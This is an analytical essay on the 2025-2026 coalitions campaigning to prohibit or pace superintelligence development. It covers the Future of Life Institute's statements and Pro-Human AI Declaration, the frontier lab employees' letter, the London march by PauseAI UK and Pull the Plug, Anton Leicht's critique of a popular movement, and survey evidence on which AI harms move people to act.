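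The statement's short introduction lists several fears that might lead someone to sign, including economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes its stated purpose of creating "common knowledge" of the opposition, meaning that opponents of a race would learn how many others agreed with them and know that the others had learned it too. Yudkowsky had wanted silent supporters to speak up for much the same reason.

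The statement doesn't specify who would impose the ban, which systems it would cover, or how many scientists would count as a consensus. Researchers who later worked out the details proposed an international agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades, which some signers may not have had in mind.

The signers agree on starting a prohibition but may disagree about when to end it, because the two conditions suit different people. Someone who mainly fears extinction might be satisfied once scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe. A union could still object that even a safe superintelligence would take its members' jobs, and use the second condition to argue for keeping the ban.

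In January 2026 the Institute invited about 90 people to New Orleans to agree on a longer text. The guests included church leaders, union officials, progressive organisers and Trump supporters. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), they didn't know who else was coming until they walked into the room.

The Institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed an earlier set of principles from its 2017 conference, but Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, had noticed that companies tended to dominate such meetings through their size and money. Leaving them out also made agreement easier, because the people most likely to object were absent.

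The meeting produced the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. One repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would forbid companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, require labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, deny AI systems legal personhood, and create criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

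*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies among the supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration's website also shows the logos of ControlAI and PauseAI, so groups that built their own campaigns around a single demand were willing to sign a text with 33 demands.

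They could do so because signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, a rule similar in looseness to the one Akimov had wanted for the Russian party in 1903. Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won the approval of 94 per cent of those attending. If all 33 had exactly that much support and the objections fell at random, only about 13 per cent of the participants would accept every principle (0.94³³). The true share was probably higher, since most principles had more support and the same few people may have objected to several. But a rule requiring full acceptance would still have lost some signers over a single principle.

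The loose wording makes it unclear what signers have committed to. A church may care most about the principle on family and faith and have no opinion about AI systems that improve themselves. The declaration doesn't rank the principles, so a legislator can't tell from it whether the signers would support a bill that satisfied five of them but ignored the ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, not the coalition, wrote the preamble, according to its *Keep The Future Human* (2026).

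The Institute also polled American voters on the principles in February. According to Nguyen, even the least popular one, against monopolies and concentrated control, had 69 per cent support. This suggests that few voters would find the declaration offensive. But people can agree with a principle in a survey without deciding what they would give up for it, and a coalition has to decide that when it negotiates.

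More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed the third text, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

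The open letter from frontier lab employees asks for the ability to slow down AI development but does not call for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised this distinction because it let people sign without agreeing that it was time for a slowdown. The signers' comments differed widely. One OpenAI employee was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Leo Gao, wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, and a third, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

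Soares objected that the letter was vague. He suspected that readers would take the "emerging risks" that society may need time to "address" to be recent security failures, while many signers meant the possible replacement of humanity by machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. The signers apparently knew they disagreed, so they were not quite a conflationary alliance, although they could look like one to outsiders reading the letter.

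One estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, put the signers at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign. Amodei, who had not signed the call for a prohibition, signed this letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The weaker request gained the support of people who would have to carry out a slowdown, but it left open who would order one, what evidence would justify it, and how much development should slow.

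### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches and panel discussions for nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. The planned speakers included union presidents, members of Congress from both parties and the Archbishop of San Francisco, according to The National. Parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots also attended.

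WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the two men spoke one after the other and both attacked the leaders of AI companies. Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the 2025 statement would allow the ban to end. He also hoped that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to limit the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

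These differences affect how the coalition answers the main argument against it in Congress. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States could not pause AI because China would overtake it. Sanders wanted to persuade China to pause too, while Bannon wanted to deny it American technology. A government could try both, as the United States restricted trade with the Soviet Union while negotiating over nuclear weapons. But a legislator who asked the Assembly for its policy on China would have received two different answers.

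Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The Assembly may have encouraged her, but Amodei had called for slower development four days before her announcement, with support from Altman and Musk, so she had other reasons to speak that week.

Congress was also considering a narrower response, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to protect Americans from higher energy costs caused by new data centres. The House was due to vote on it as early as the day of the Assembly. The bill could satisfy somebody who had joined the campaign because of energy costs, but it would do nothing for the bereaved parents or for people who feared extinction. It could therefore divide the coalition even if its sponsors did not intend that.

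### A coalition with a steering committee

A standing coalition has to make decisions more often than the organisers of a one-day event. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including the foreign policy think tank Atlantic Council and the AI Whistleblowers Initiative. It has a chief executive, an executive director and a steering committee made up of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

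A small committee can act much more often than a meeting of all the members. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving a proposal, as in the earlier example, all fifty organisations would approve about one proposal in 200, while a majority of a five-member committee would approve about 99 in 100. A committee helps only if the other members accept its decisions or can stay out of campaigns they dislike. If they have to campaign for whatever it chooses, some will leave.

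The Pro-Human AI Coalition works in five areas: coordinating policy, designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", working with countries other than the United States and China, developing campaign messages, and promoting demand for better AI products. An organisation can help with one and ignore the rest, but some of these areas could still conflict. A group that wants to stop the development of more powerful AI might be happy with useful, limited products but worry about open systems, because a model that anyone may copy is hard to withdraw.

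The Future of Life Institute has been central to all these projects except the employees' letter. It released the 2025 statement, hosted the New Orleans meeting, organised the Assembly and sits on the steering committee. Tegmark spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, the president of the teachers' union, before the union signed the declaration. An organiser that can bring these groups together is valuable, but relying on only one makes the alliance vulnerable if that organiser runs short of money or loses the partners' trust.

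In February 2026 the Institute also launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity, the Institute couldn't use the campaign to endorse candidates. The campaign supports the declaration's general message, but the Institute runs it, so it is weak evidence that the signers can carry out a plan together.

Weingarten thought the signers could do more. She told Nguyen that her union alone could put only limited pressure on legislators, but that legislators would be nervous if several unions, religious organisations and some political opponents all asked for the same thing. "And you start with a statement of principles," she said. Her plan would work only if the groups went on to ask for the same law.

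### Blocking a federal ban on state laws

A coalition needs less agreement to stop a law than to write one. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pre-empt state AI laws by proposing a ten-year ban on states enforcing them, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, said it led a coalition of more than 140 groups against the ban, and that its campaigns had prompted more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies. Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn opposed the ban from the right.

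Shortly before the vote, Blackburn reached a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the ban. Their version of the ban would have lasted five years and exempted some state laws protecting children and performers, but critics thought the exemptions were too weak. The compromise might have satisfied some parents and musicians while giving other opponents nothing, but Blackburn withdrew from it within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

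The vote exaggerates the strength of the opposition, since even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail. It is also unclear who deserves the credit. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thought Bannon's side had mattered far more than PauseAI. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argues that senators took the opposition seriously because they believed it was spontaneous. Demand Progress emphasised its own campaigns.

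The opponents didn't need a common plan. A listener to Bannon's show and a supporter of Demand Progress could call the same senator and ask for the same vote without knowing about each other. They also didn't have to agree on an alternative to the ban, because defeating it would let each state keep its existing laws. That outcome was unusually convenient for a negative coalition, since parents could protect one state's rules on chatbots while actors protected another's rules on digital copies of performers.

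But the opponents had to defend that victory repeatedly. In November 2025 Trump again demanded a single federal standard, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells 'crazy' implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill and then left it out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reported that Congress had still not passed a ban on state AI laws in late December. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, but this one moved part of the dispute to the courts, where calls from voters have much less influence.

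By September 2026 Johnson was telling critics that companies, not Congress, should police safety. As long as Republican leaders offered little federal regulation in exchange for pre-emption, opponents could easily stay united. A bill that overrode state laws but also banned superintelligence would test that unity more. Someone who fears extinction might gladly accept the trade, while a parents' group that had spent years winning a state law on chatbots might fight it. The 2025 Senate vote is little evidence of how the coalition would respond to such a bill.

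### PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug in London

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched through London with groups whose main concerns differed from its own. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) named Pull the Plug and Assemble as partners.

| Group | Main concern | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | Loss of control over future AI | Company heads to support a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international rules |
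| Pull the Plug | Harm from AI products already in use | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on how AI should develop |
| Assemble | Too little public influence on political decisions | Wider use of citizens' assemblies |

Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, founded Pull the Plug at the end of 2025 with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Lurken told Transformer that both sides of the argument over AI's present and future harms had good points and would have to come together to make an impact.

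PauseAI UK still kept its own sign-up page and demands, to keep its message focused on future AI. Its organisers found that most people in AI safety liked the idea of broad protests but had misgivings when a partner didn't emphasise existential risk. Separate sign-up pages also let each group recruit the people who had come for its cause. With a single list, the groups would have had to decide who could write to everyone afterwards, and about what.

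The marchers walked from OpenAI's office past Meta's and Google's. At the stops, PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction, while Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the company with their jobs, data and children. A campaign group that had organised protests against data centres the same weekend supported the march. Many marchers mentioned water use and energy, and three picture-book makers complained that AI companies were copying their work.

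Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they had different concerns but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". That was only roughly true. One musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow legitimate uses of AI. Pull the Plug wanted a citizens' assembly, which might hear the evidence and decide that development should continue. The heads of the AI companies could meet PauseAI's demand by agreeing among themselves to pause, without giving the public any say.

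One critic in the AI-safety community thought citizens' assemblies on AI would probably be a disaster, because much of the public had been misinformed about vaccines and nuclear power. A defender replied that assembly members study a question in depth and hear from experts before deciding. People could join the march without resolving this disagreement. It ended with participants discussing their fears in small groups, which suited people who wanted different things from the government.

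Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including the discussion, compared with about 300 at the peak of the march. These figures don't show how many came because of the alliance. Comparing the two sign-up lists would give a better idea.

Each group has since organised its own marches. PauseAI UK held one later in 2026, and the participants quoted by Yeni Şafak all warned of extinction. One said cyber security was also important but that superintelligence was a separate risk. Pull the Plug called a march for 5 December, starting outside the BBC. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists complaints about misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, and doesn't mention extinction. People can sign up for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc.

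The groups had different demands and lists of supporters from the start, so either could hold its own event without breaking an agreement. Their separate dates therefore don't show that they quarrelled or stopped working together. United for Peace and Justice, by contrast, announced in 2005 that it would no longer work with ANSWER.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

Leicht published his essay two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in 2025. He expected a popular AI-safety movement to do more harm than good, even for people who shared its fears.

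He argued first that movements need demands that stay the same, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A campaign to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, would already be unworkable. So would a campaign for a fixed limit on computing power, because companies have found other ways to improve their models. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with different reasons for leaving, but it could not easily redirect them to another cause afterwards. Road-safety campaigners can justify new demands by citing the number of deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

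A demand to prohibit superintelligence avoids part of this problem because it doesn't name a model or an amount of computing power. In September 2025, Leicht wrote that AI safety lacked a goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, and the October 2025 statement supplied one. Its supporters still need experts to turn the demand into a law and to revise the technical rules as AI changes. Leicht warns that politicians might then please the public with something that looks like AI regulation but does little about the danger. The 2026 bill on electricity costs shows that Congress can easily turn to a more popular AI issue.

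He also expected other causes to take over the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so organisers would have to appeal to feelings about jobs, inequality, the environment or large technology companies. People who joined for those reasons would soon outnumber the rest. Transformer calls the result an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, where the law that eventually passes no longer addresses existential risk.

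Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, replied that these all have the same cause, which is that a few investors and executives are concentrating power and no one can restrain them. He thinks this endangers both people's jobs and their survival. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to reach that subject by "side roads". He imagines a family in Ohio where the father fears new AI rules at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and a teenager spends hours with a chatbot. Sherman would start with whichever of these the family wants to talk about.

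Harms with a common cause can still need different remedies. A government could retrain the father, move the data centre and restrict the chatbot without slowing the development of superintelligence. People who joined over jobs may also refuse to support the measures considered necessary by experts who worry about superintelligence. One sceptic of broad protests gave the example of a ban on private individuals owning more than eight of the specialised chips that run AI. He thought the public would accept such drastic rules only if it understood what superintelligence was, so he considered talking about unrelated harms mostly a distraction.

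McCoy and Sherman's better argument is about power. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the AI industry, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks AI-safety advocates can't match the network's influence through persuasion, so they need allies with votes and organisations of their own. He argues that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that groups that stay away won't affect what it contains. Existential risk already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation. Advocates for a concern that ranks so low have less to lose from sharing a platform, but they also have little say when the partners decide what to drop.

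Leicht's third argument is that paying to build a movement would make genuine public support look artificial. Senators listened to the callers of 2025 because they saw them as a sign that many more people felt the same way. If donors had recruited those callers, supporters of the ban could have dismissed them. Some opponents reply that a vote counts the same no matter who encouraged the voter. Leicht answers that politicians care little about 5,000 activists themselves and want to know how many other people share their view.

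The Future of Life Institute's large role in the pro-human campaigns makes it easier for critics to dismiss them as a donor's invention. Politicians would find it hard to dismiss the American Federation of Teachers that way, because it existed long before the campaigns, has its own members, and had written its own guidelines on AI in schools. Joe Allen, who attended the New Orleans meeting, told the other guests that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that they could only inspire one.

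Finally, Leicht feared that the public would blame careful researchers for the movement's worst members. He accepted that a radical group can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly separate, which is unlikely if the same donors fund both. For example, the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the language. The attack on Altman's house also gave opponents a reason to associate AI safety with violence. The Transformer article replies that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives.

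Leicht didn't want AI safety to rely on experts alone, and recommended narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as workers on employment or artists on copyright. His example was Encode, a youth organisation that had made progress with legislation on sexual images of children. Leicht and McCoy both want unions and parents to put pressure on Congress, but they disagree about whether those groups should belong to a movement that also campaigns on extinction risk. Leicht would keep the groups separate, so that one group's mistakes do less damage to the others and none of them has to change its demands.

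Neither man can cite a close precedent. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, complained that the field wants proof that broadening will work before it tries. His complaint is fair, since nobody can get that proof without trying. But the lack of proof is also a reason to begin with alliances that are easy to leave, like the one in London.

### Which harms make people willing to act

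Some of this dispute depends on how the public responds to different messages. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. The group had registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

| Harm | Score on the willingness index |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
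| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation, so some of them acted on the willingness they had expressed. The results support Sherman's advice to begin with harms that people can already see. They also fit the London march, where a general call to protest brought out many people who talked about water and energy.

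The top message scored exactly 100, so the index probably scores the messages relative to one another. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act. A different description of extinction might have scored higher. Signing a petition at the end of a survey is also much easier than giving up a Saturday. Fear is not the same as willingness to act, since other research by Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

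A campaign for a pause also has to consider what its recruits will support later. Suppose, for illustration, that a message about the environment attracts 70 people and one about extinction attracts 15. If the government then offers cleaner data centres, and 10 of the first group and 12 of the second still support a pause, the extinction message has produced more lasting supporters. The environmental message would produce more if a fifth of its recruits came to support a pause. The trial didn't follow people long enough to show which outcome is more likely.

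In Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is some evidence that people can worry about both, though it doesn't settle whether attention to present-day harms reduces concern about extinction. Even if people can worry about both, a legislature has limited time, and a coalition has to decide which demand to give up first.

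The trial measured individuals' reactions, but the difficulty for a coalition is getting its members to agree. An environmental group and PauseAI could each recruit successfully and then disagree about whether to accept a law on data centres. Coalition organisers would learn more from an experiment in which researchers gave people from both groups a joint demand, offered each side a partial concession, and counted how many still insisted on the original demand.
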